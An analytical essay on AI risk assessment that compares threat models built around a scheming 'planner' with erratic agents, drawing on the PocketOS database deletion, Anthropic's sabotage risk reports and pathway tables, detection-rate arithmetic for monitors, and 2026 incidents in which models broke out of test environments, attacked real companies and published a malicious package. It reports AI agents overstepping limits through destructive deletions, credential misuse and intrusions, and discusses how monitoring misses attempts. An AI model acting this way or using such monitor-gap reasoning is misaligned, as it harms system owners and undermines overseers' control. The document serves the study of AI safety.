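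The experiment tested students playing for a few dollars, so their scores don't measure how often AI agents go wrong. But it shows that a plan built around an opponent's preferences can do worse than one that ignores those preferences, even when the opponent is trying to win.

### Three deletions

An AI agent's deletion of PocketOS's data in April 2026 served nobody. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the company's side of the story. The agent was running in Cursor, a popular coding tool, and decided to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for the credential it needed and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

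Staff had created the credential to add and remove web domains. Crane says they didn't know it also gave full control of the company's Railway account. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That explanation may not be reliable, but Railway doesn't dispute the deletion. Railway's own post about the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command.

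Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they were lost too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, car rental firms had customers arriving to collect vehicles and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. It also changed its interface, which had previously carried out such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them.

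A planner would have gained nothing from deleting the database and would have lost valuable access. The credential gave full control of the company's hosting account, and nobody at the company knew it was so powerful. A patient attacker hopes to find a credential like that, and could have used it to copy customer records or quietly change the software for months. The agent instead used it for a deletion so conspicuous that Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Crane's public post drew more than 6.8 million views, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports. An assessor who imagined a planner with that credential would have worried about theft and hidden changes, and would have had little reason to think about deletion.

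One of the agent's steps does look like a planner's work. It searched for a credential it hadn't been given for the task, as an attacker would. A safeguard against that step could have stopped either the agent or an attacker.

The evidence for the September case is much thinner. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's complaint that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in that time. The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and the article's headline includes the word "allegedly". In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that the agent announced the damage in those words and apologised.

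If that is what happened, a planner had no more reason to do it than to delete the PocketOS database. It would have gained nothing from the loss of the files, and the developer would have had good reason to stop using it. A planner that wanted something from the project would have tried to keep working on it, and wouldn't have volunteered a confession.

The October case may not have involved AI at all. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"; Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Its unnamed sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*, and that the agent had deleted all of it, destroying hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew of no AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season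 of a Swedish reality* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the start.

TV4 then investigated and blamed human error. Five days after the first stories, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that, according to TV4's programme director, a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the programme makers can re-edit the season, and TV4 has moved the launch to 2027. Outsiders can't be certain of the cause, because TV4 ran the investigation itself and *Aftonbladet*'s sources remain unnamed. On present evidence, though, this shouldn't count as an AI incident.

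Even so, a planner who broke into that server would have gained nothing by deleting the season, but could have leaked it before the premiere or demanded money for its return. If TV4 is right, someone with ordinary access and no motive did the damage. People lost data this way long before AI agents existed.

In all three stories, the act as described was bad for the owners and would have been bad for a planner too. A general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum game, can have outcomes in which both sides lose. A competent attacker avoids them, so a defender who prepares only for competent attackers can fail to guard against them.

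### Destroying things on purpose

Defenders of the planner assumption can reply that hostile agents sometimes have reasons to destroy things. An agent might threaten to wipe a company's data unless the staff leave it running. It might delete a database to keep everyone busy while it does something else, and Crane's lost Saturday shows how well that could work. It might also destroy logs of its earlier actions.

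These pathways are real, and an assessment should include them. But the agent's purpose affects how it would delete the data. Blackmail only works while the victim can still get the data back, so a blackmailer would lock or copy the data before making a demand. The PocketOS agent destroyed the data and the backups together and asked for nothing. A distraction works best when suspicion falls on someone else, but the agent was the obvious suspect in this deletion.

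An assessor who adds blackmail to the list may well recommend keeping backups with a separate provider, which would also help after an accident. But the assessor's estimate of how often the company will need them would still be based only on how often an agent turns to blackmail, and would leave out mistakes by agents.

A better reply is that testers told simply to do as much damage as they can would think of deletion almost immediately. At PocketOS they would have needed only to find the credential and read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. So a test team with those instructions could have found this weakness before the agent did.

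Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by saying that it shouldn't have been possible and "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how AI agents behave. Nobody has published what those tests covered. But the testers' instructions matter a great deal, because a team told to play a planner would have had no reason to report a deletion that the company was sure to notice.

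Testers told to do the most damage are acting as a harm-maximiser, so their success is a reason to assume a harm-maximiser. It doesn't show that analysing a planner would have found the same acts.

The same is true of the argument that we don't know what a planner would want, and so should allow for anything. For any behaviour *b*, there is some goal that makes *b* the best choice, if only the goal of doing *b*. An assessor who takes the worst case over every possible goal *U* therefore gets

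max over *U* of L(planner with goal *U*) = max over *b* of L(*b*)

The right-hand side does cover erratic agents, but an assessor who uses it has given up every conclusion that depended on the planner's aims.

Maximin protected the pirates against any choice a player could make, but the best robust plan scored better against real players because it didn't put guards at doors that hardly anyone chose. Companies also have limited staff to review what their agents do, so it makes sense to assign them where trouble is likely. To do that safely, a company needs to know where its agents go wrong.

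Knowing how attackers tend to misjudge a defense can help the defender a lot. When players had seen no patrols, a plan that ignored their tendency to assume evenly spread guards averaged −1.46 in one set of payoffs, and a plan that took full account of it averaged 0.7. Pita and colleagues could not have proved beforehand that people would behave this way. They ran the experiment because, they wrote, the usual proofs aren't enough once an attacker may depart from her best choice.

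## Safety arguments that rely on the fear of being caught

A planning adversary would have left the PocketOS database alone, partly because the company was bound to notice the loss. Many safety arguments rely on this kind of restraint. The defender leaves the harmful act possible but makes getting caught likely enough that an adversary who wants to keep operating decides against it. This is usually easier than prevention, but it works only if the adversary cares about being caught.

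### Cheaters who would rather not be caught

Cryptographers have an exact version of the argument in secure computation, where people who don't trust one another calculate something from their combined private data. For example, two hospitals might want to know how many patients they share without showing each other their lists. An honest go-between could take both lists, announce the number and forget the rest. A cryptographic protocol replaces the go-between with messages between the hospitals that should reveal nothing beyond that number.

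Designers of these protocols traditionally planned for one of two opponents. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest parties were fast but gave weak protection, and very few protocols for malicious parties were efficient enough to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an opponent between the two, which they had first presented in 2007. A covert adversary is willing to cheat in any way but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and diplomats, who can't risk the embarrassment of being caught, as well as participants in an election for country club president.

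Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of detection, ε, which they call the deterrence factor. Cheating means achieving something that the honest go-between would have made impossible, such as reading the other hospital's list. If a party's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the others must detect it with probability at least ε × *p*. The bound includes *p* because a party that plays honestly 99 times out of 100 leaves nothing to detect in those 99, so no protocol could catch it half the time.

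One of their protocols shows where such a number comes from. One party prepares a scrambled version of the whole calculation for the other to run. To discourage tampering, it has to prepare ℓ copies. The other party picks one copy at random to use and inspects all the rest. Someone who tampers with one copy out of three escapes only if the inspector happens to pick that copy, so the chance of detection is two thirds. The protocol also splits each piece of input into *m* random shares to prevent another kind of cheating. The overall figure is

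ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*))

With ℓ and *m* both equal to 3, this is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Setting both to 10 raises it to about 9/10 but takes more resources.

Whether ε = 1/2 is enough depends on the cheater. Suppose that it gains *g* by cheating undetected and loses *c* if someone detects it. Aumann and Lindell define covert security in three versions, and in the strictest one a detected cheater learns nothing. An attempt is then worth

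(1 − ε) × *g* − ε × *c*

At ε = 1/2, the expected payoff from cheating is negative whenever *c*, the loss from a scandal, is larger than *g*, the gain from getting the list. A hospital in that position won't try. For a party that doesn't mind detection, *c* is 0, so an attempt is always worth making and may get the list half the time. A hospital with faulty software isn't weighing gains and losses, but if the fault happens to have the same effect as cheating, it too can go undetected half the time.

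In a weaker version, the cheater keeps what it learned even when the others detect the cheating. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. The party that doesn't mind being caught then gets the list on every attempt, and ε only determines how often the other hospital finds out.

Aumann and Lindell's definition covers every adversary, whatever its goals, and the detection rate holds for all of them, but they acknowledge that the guarantee "does not preclude successful cheating". The adversary's goals matter only to whether the risk of detection deters it. An assessor who has shown that this risk would deter a planner can still use the detection rate for an erratic agent, but can't conclude that the agent will make no attempts.

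A later refinement widens the gap between the two. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes protocols that give the honest party a certificate of the cheating to publish or show to a judge. The argument is that people fear public humiliation and legal trouble so much more than private exposure that even a small ε will deter them. The certificate raises *c* and leaves ε unchanged. A designer who therefore lowers ε from 0.5 to 0.1 may lose nothing against a party with a reputation to protect, but a party with no such worries can now cheat successfully nine times in ten instead of five.

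### Many attempts and a single act

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes this kind of argument about Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's staff used heavily for coding and research. It considers whether the model could sabotage that work without anyone stopping it. Employees report odd behaviour, people review code before it enters the shared codebase, and an automated monitor checks at least 10% of most users' Claude Code prompts after the fact. Anthropic didn't think any one measure gave strong assurance, but was reasonably confident that together they would probably expose a model that made many sabotage attempts.

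Anthropic then argued that "just a handful" of unambiguous detections could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. It also expected that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so staff would probably have time to step in.

Detection can stop sabotage even if the model doesn't fear being caught, because staff can remove the model partway through. But the harm has to require many acts or a long time, so that staff who discover part of the plan can prevent the rest.

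If staff notice each attempt with probability *d*, independently of the others, Jones and colleagues' formula for rare events gives the probability that they notice at least one of *k* attempts:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

The table uses *d* = 0.1, which assumes that the monitor reads exactly a tenth of the activity and recognises every attempt it reads, and that nobody else notices any. The real figure could be higher, since employees may also notice attempts, or lower, since monitors make mistakes. In the last column, "a handful" means five.

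| Number of attempts | Chance that staff notice at least one | Chance that staff notice at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A saboteur that needs fifty attempts will almost certainly give itself away at least once. If the company waits for five clear cases before acting, it has not much better than an even chance of stopping the campaign, though it would almost certainly stop a campaign of a hundred attempts. Anthropic also said that catching even a low percentage of attempts to tamper with its safety research would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others.

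The chance of detecting a single act is 10%, and even that overstates the protection, because noticing an irreversible act afterwards doesn't help. The founder of PocketOS noticed his loss within minutes, but by then it was too late.

Anthropic acknowledged part of this, writing that the fewer harmful acts a pathway needs, and the simpler they are, the more the assessment has to discuss safeguards specific to that pathway. In its table of eight pathways, all those rated as needing few acts are also rated as needing very complex ones. Anthropic also admitted that its automated monitors didn't cover some internal uses or any outside customers.

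The assumption that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught can also fail. If a monitor misses a certain kind of act for a reason that applies every time, it is no more likely to catch that act in fifty attempts than in one.

### Whether careless agents give early warning

Defenders of the planner assumption can reasonably reply that a careless agent doesn't hide its mistakes, so staff should notice them more easily than sabotage. The agent should also make many small mistakes before a disastrous one, which would give people time to fix the cause. In the formula, both *d* and *k* would be large. Anthropic similarly suggested that a misaligned model's first attempt to spread a harmful plan to other copies might produce "erratic easy-to-notice behaviors".

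Several incidents in 2026 can be used to test this reply. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

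The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. The model downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's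 systems and stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic disclosed another case in September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command to quit didn't work. It then broke into a stranger's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

These incidents went unnoticed for months. The first three cases involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. The earliest of the six dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, a day after it started looking. By 30 July, when it published its findings, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the January case only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts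 and had Claude read the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggested that staff would notice if its models were behaving badly. In his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that they hadn't noticed these intrusions until OpenAI's announcement prompted them to look, which he took as evidence against the detection argument.

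Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives part of the explanation. The company had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but it generally checked evaluations afterwards, by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size. If it was one in ten transcripts, there was a 34% chance that it included at least one of Opus 4.7's four runs, and a 10% chance for each of the other incidents. The automated reviewer would then have had to recognise the incident in the transcript.

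The agents were certainly conspicuous. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. It later ran the transcripts of the first three incidents through the classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks in released products. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in every transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic's new live monitors for test environments also caught the behaviour reliably.

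A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did less well. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. At that rate, the run's nearly 1,900 actions would give roughly nineteen flags. By the formula, at least one flag was almost certain, but a person might still not notice an attack from a few flags scattered through a long transcript.

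PyPI's own security systems detected one of the attacks at the time and removed the malicious package in less than an hour. By then, the fifteen systems had installed it and the login details had leaked.

The reply is right that careless agents are easier to detect, but in these incidents that could have prevented harm only if a live monitor had been running. There was also less warning than the reply assumes. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models and described them publicly, but its pre-release tests didn't show that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

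### What Anthropic concluded about motives

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been misled. It saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. By 31 August, it blamed two faults in the models as well as the faulty set-up: recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

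The September assessment kept both, calling the first "biased reasoning". It also conceded that the July post had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%. Adding clues that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but hardly changed what it did. It stopped trying to publish the package by its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet.

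The researchers found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempts to evade oversight. They did see one small sign that Mythos 5's answers depended on who would see them. When asked whether its actions could do real harm, it said they could in 27% of answers if it had been told that the operators wouldn't see its reply, and in 13% otherwise. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and the company has given METR wide access to the transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

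If the account is right, a higher chance of exposure would probably not have restrained these models much, but explicit limits and a legitimate way to stop did restrain them in reruns, without any threat. When researchers reran a key moment of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model took action against the real company's site about 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when it had evidence that the business was genuine. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. When the internal research model's instructions offered it a legitimate way to end an impossible task, it gave up soon after its target disappeared in every rerun.

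### After someone notices

Anthropic's detection argument assumes that staff will withdraw or severely restrict a saboteur once they catch it. They are unlikely to be as strict with an agent that seems merely careless. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began searching its records. It strengthened the isolation of its riskiest test environments and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts. By 31 August the tests were running again, inside the company and at outside partners. Mythos 5 was still available to selected partners without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was drawing up rules for those partners.

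Fixing the kind of mistake that staff notice and keeping the agent running can be sensible, but it lets more mistakes happen than withdrawing the agent would. Suppose an agent would make thirty damaging mistakes a year if left alone, three of each of ten kinds, and staff notice one in ten. If they withdraw the agent as soon as they notice a mistake, about 10 of the thirty will happen on average. If they fix only the kind of mistake they noticed and keep the agent running, about 27 will happen.

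Mowshowitz raises a related doubt about the August report's argument that a saboteur would have to give itself away at least once. In his view, this helps only if staff can tell the dangerous behaviour from the misbehaviour they already detect and tolerate.

Fixing works much better when the mistakes share a cause. If all thirty came through one open internet connection, closing it at the first detection would stop the rest just as well as withdrawing the agent, and about 10 would happen either way. All four of Anthropic's incidents came through environments built by the same partner. But closing the connection doesn't remove a model's willingness to misuse the next one. In simulated exercises that Anthropic designed to provoke the same behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

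## Lists of deliberate pathways and the single unplanned action

Before assessors can estimate how likely staff are to catch a harmful act, they must decide which acts to consider. An agent with a command line can do too many things for assessors to examine them all, so they choose a manageable number of pathways, or sequences of steps by which an AI's actions could lead to a catastrophe, and argue that each one is unlikely. This is reassuring only if the list includes the ways things actually go wrong, and assessors who start by asking what a hostile AI might try will tend to miss accidents.

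### The February 2026 list

The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how the method works. Anthropic was worried that a model with powerful access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, could tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might do this because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or occasionally, or because it makes "more innocent mistakes" where the stakes are high. Anthropic's summary of the threat gave the example of a model altering the results of safety research, "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals".

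The initial description of the threat therefore included mistakes, but the analysis has no section dedicated to them. Anthropic focused on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals that it pursued consistently and tried to hide. It also considered whether the model might adopt such a goal in a narrow set of circumstances.

Anthropic did discuss reckless behaviour by Opus 4.6. In tests, the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission and, on rare occasions, sent unauthorised emails. During internal trials, it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software into protected systems. Anthropic attributed most of the model's failures to overeagerness and to pursuing users' strongly worded goals too hard. It concluded that such failures "seem unlikely to contribute to any of the risk pathways" it went on to describe.

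That may well be true, but it depends on which pathways are on the list. Two months later, an agent running the same model found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete PocketOS's database. This wasn't a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense, but the kind of behaviour Anthropic had noticed and set aside did serious damage without following any pathway on the list.

Anthropic described eight pathways and rated the acts each would require by frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single act would be). It also rated how much reassurance it drew from the model's apparent lack of propensity for such acts, and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

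| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of propensity | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage of a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code for future misaligned models to exploit | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
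| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unauthorised, unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI companies | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

The ratings mostly trade off against each other. A model could slow down safety research by deliberately working badly. The acts could be simple, such as writing buggy code, but it would have to do them very often without performing so much worse than usual that someone investigated. A model might need to plant a hidden flaw in the code only once, but the flaw would have to be easy for a later AI to find and hard for Anthropic's staff to notice.

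None of the pathways can be completed with only a few easy acts. The "varied" rating doesn't clearly cover that case, because Anthropic described the risks at other AI companies as analogous to its internal risks.

An erratic agent can complete a pathway whose steps are few and easy. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a year and makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every million tasks. If a pathway needs only one such mistake, the chance that the agent makes it at least once in the year is about 63%. If the pathway needs ten, the chance that the agent makes that many or more is about one in nine million.

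An erratic agent almost certainly won't follow several of the difficult pathways on the list either, because no agent copies itself to a rented server, pays the bills and hides the traffic by accident. The list also leaves out the kind of single unplanned action that such an agent might take.

### Accidental versions of the pathways

Several of the eight pathways have an accidental counterpart that leads to much the same outcome, so readers can check which of Anthropic's reassurances still apply when nobody intends harm.

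Anthropic's strongest reassurance about poor work across safety research was that Opus 4.6 showed no sign of wanting to work badly. That doesn't help if the model works badly while trying to do well. The monitoring argument is also weaker in that case. Anthropic thought that a model that regularly sabotaged its work would probably discuss its intentions in its written reasoning, where a person or a monitor could read them, but a model that sincerely believes its faulty code is correct has no such intentions to discuss.

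One of the weaker reassurances about sabotage also applies to unintentionally bad work, because human review limits the damage from both. People still took part in every critical piece of the research and reviewed the results, so Anthropic estimated that selective sabotage would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment or safeguard.

Anthropic is in a better position on sabotage of a few important experiments. It rated this pathway as highly complex partly because its researchers already try hard to stop ordinary bugs from leading them to wrong conclusions. They avoid relying too much on any single result, and they investigate a finding in more ways as they come to depend on it. A saboteur would have to get past these precautions, which were meant for accidents. This reverses the usual inference, since a defence against carelessness also hinders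 an adversary.

Training data can be flawed without anyone poisoning it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company checks its training exercises beforehand for flaws that might reward bad behaviour. Anthropic found and fixed many problems this way, but the model still trained on some faulty exercises.

The closest match is the unauthorised copy running inside the company. In February, Anthropic thought this would be highly complex, since the model would have to escape its safeguards and then keep working undetected. It also conceded that even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

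Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a case that began quite differently, according to a cybersecurity blogger's post on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring didn't cover it. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and these also ran outside the monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that people had running on the cluster. Staff found out about the agents only because of the damage.

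Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

This was much less than the persistent deployment Anthropic had described in February. But the high complexity rating was based on the assumption that a model would have to escape oversight itself. Here, gaps in monitoring and a set of old instructions had already left the model without oversight, so it only had to do as it was told and then make a mistake.

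### What Anthropic claimed about everything else

Anthropic knew that its list was incomplete. Under the heading "Other pathways" in its February report, it acknowledged that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks. It therefore made what it called a narrower claim, that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk", and didn't argue that the list was sufficient.

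The claim depends on what counts as a similar mitigation. Blackmail of an executive by a hostile model is not on the list of pathways, but Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals would still bear on that risk. The same evidence is of little use in assessing the risk of an accident. In the table, lack of propensity is the only reassurance that Anthropic never rated as weak. Without it, an assessor is left mostly with monitoring, which Anthropic rated as weak for three of the eight pathways and moderate for the other five.

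Anthropic's rule is that pathways needing fewer and simpler acts require more discussion of specific safeguards. Under that rule, a harm that takes one easy act should get the most discussion.

The coverage claim would be more plausible if "relevant risk" meant only risk from models with bad goals, but that reading would leave out one of the three causes Anthropic began with.

### From the pilot to the August report

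Anthropic first tried this method on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it presented as practice for obligations it might face later. Its evidence was that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, bad at covering its tracks and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic found this strongly reassuring about harms a model could cause only by working carefully and secretly for a long time, but said it gave "less reassurance" about harms that could result from one-off actions.

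A single easy act doesn't require a model to be reliable over many hours or good at deception. Anthropic was thinking of misaligned acts, but the same logic applies to blunders.

Anthropic later dropped one of the pilot's nine pathways, in which a model leaks the company's secrets in order to harm it. Of all the entries on these lists, this is probably the closest to a one-off action, since a leak can take a single message. Anthropic said that it was less able to rule out this pathway than any of the others, but also that this pathway was the furthest removed from direct catastrophe, which may be why Anthropic dropped it.

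Unlike the February report, the April update on Mythos Preview explicitly states what its threat model leaves out. Anthropic repeated its earlier summary of the threat almost word for word, but in the example of altering safety research, it removed the phrase about doing so inadvertently. It added that the threat model doesn't cover "honest mistakes" or deliberate misuse. The threat model does cover harm that an AI model causes as an unintended side effect of a misaligned action.

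The assessment covers reckless actions but not erratic ones. It includes the loss of a research archive if an agent deletes it while knowingly breaking a safety rule to finish its task, but not if an agent deletes it after misreading a folder name.

It is better to exclude something clearly than to leave readers unsure whether it is covered, but readers then have to remember the exclusion when they reach the conclusion. Anthropic opened the April update by asking whether Mythos Preview posed a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to serious harm later, and it answered that the overall risk was very low. That answer doesn't cover actions taken by mistake, although the question does.

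The April list also had only six pathways. Anthropic left out other AI companies and governments because it had released the model to only a small set of customers. In August, Anthropic restored both and gave a more formal argument.

Mowshowitz reports that the August threat model also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. This fits the definition of misalignment he quotes from the report, which applies to computations, meaning the processing inside a model in a particular situation. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

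He and Yu describe an agent that deleted a company's backups because it misunderstood the name of a folder. Its reasoning was wrong, but few people would call it objectionable, so it wasn't misaligned. An agent that suspects a deletion may be dangerous and goes ahead without checking is probably misaligned. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know what was happening inside the model, and the definition of misalignment mentions interpretability tools that may not exist yet.

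The agent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster shows how hard it is to classify incidents in practice. The incident falls within the threat model if the agent knew that the jobs belonged to other people and deleted them anyway, but not if it made an honest mistake, as Anthropic believes. Nobody can settle which happened because nobody recorded what the agent did.

Mowshowitz relays a related objection from Nate Soares, a longtime researcher on AI risk, that an AI could create a misaligned system without being misaligned itself, by carelessly starting a group of sub-agents or training a new model. Under the August definitions, that is a failure of competence followed by a failure of alignment. An assessor who looks only for misalignment will start at the second step, after the mistake that caused it.

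He also says the threat model focuses on intentional harm, which seems too strong because, by his own summary, Anthropic's definition of harm-inducing misalignment includes harm that nobody intended. The threat model excludes less than he suggests, but it still excludes the erratic agent.

### Whether the list is sufficient

In February, Anthropic declined to argue that its list of pathways was sufficient, but the seventh of the eight claims in its August report is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz rejects that claim. He compares the pathways to a held-out test set, the examples that machine learning researchers keep out of training to see how a model copes with something new. If a company lists eight dangers and works out an answer to each, its success with them tells us little about how it will cope with a ninth. Dangers that nobody had thought about beforehand would be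 better evidence.

The incidents that came to light after February are something like a held-out test of the list. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic reviewed in July, its models broke into the systems of real organisations, a pathway that isn't on the list. The deletion of the cluster jobs had only its setting in common with a listed pathway.

Another case looks like a closer match. rud.is describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and removing their usual safeguards. The models took 19 actions against real targets, spread across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

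In the most serious run, the model targeted the wrong open-source project. It offered the project a real bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, then used a second account to make the change look approved. This method is very close to planting hidden flaws in code, but the model was trying to complete its exercise, not to help some future AI.

Defenders of the list can say they would expect this record, because the list is about catastrophes and none of these incidents came close to one. But Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its risk rating in August, although, as Mowshowitz notes, it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The argument from pathways hadn't changed, and the rating went up because of events that the argument didn't describe.

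Mowshowitz's other complaint is the most relevant to one-off actions. In August, Anthropic treated reversible and irreversible threats separately. For irreversible harm from use inside the company, he says, it considered only two possibilities, a persistent unauthorised copy and a model copying itself out, and justified stopping there by claiming that its threat modelling was sufficient. Both are elaborate plans, but a single act matters most when the harm is irreversible, because staff can't learn from the first attempt and prevent the next.

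### An argument from missing abilities

Google DeepMind has made a different kind of argument, based on what a model is unable to do. In 2025, its researchers published sixteen tests of abilities they considered necessary for successful scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Five tested stealth, or how well a model can reason about the people and programs overseeing it and find a way around them. The other eleven tested situational awareness, or how well it can reason about what it is, where it is running and how its developers use it. The researchers argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and that the leading models of the time showed no worrying level of either ability.

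This argument is reasonable when applied to scheming. A model that can't evade oversight is likely to get caught before it has done much, and a model that doesn't understand its own situation can't work out when it would be safe to act. The argument also has an advantage over a list of pathways because it doesn't require anyone to guess the details of the plan.

An agent can cause an accident without being able to evade oversight or understand its own situation. Nobody checked the command from the agent that deleted PocketOS's data before it reached the database. The agent didn't have to know that it was an AI, who had deployed it or whether anyone was watching. It needed only a working credential, a hosting service that carried out deletions immediately, and a wrong guess.

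The researchers limited their conclusion to harm "via scheming". Without that qualifier, it becomes "this model can't cause severe harm", a much broader claim for which the tests provide no evidence.

### Why accidents are rarely catastrophic

The best defence of these assessments is that they are about catastrophes, which accidents hardly ever cause. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It gave priority to sabotage that could raise the probability of such an event by roughly half, for example from 2% to 3%. A car rental company's lost bookings are too small a harm to count by that standard.

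A catastrophe of that size usually also has to overcome resistance, because people notice the problem, disconnect machines, restore backups and warn one another. A planner can prepare for this, or try something else if the first attempt fails. An agent that has made a mistake does not follow it up, and may even help repair the damage.

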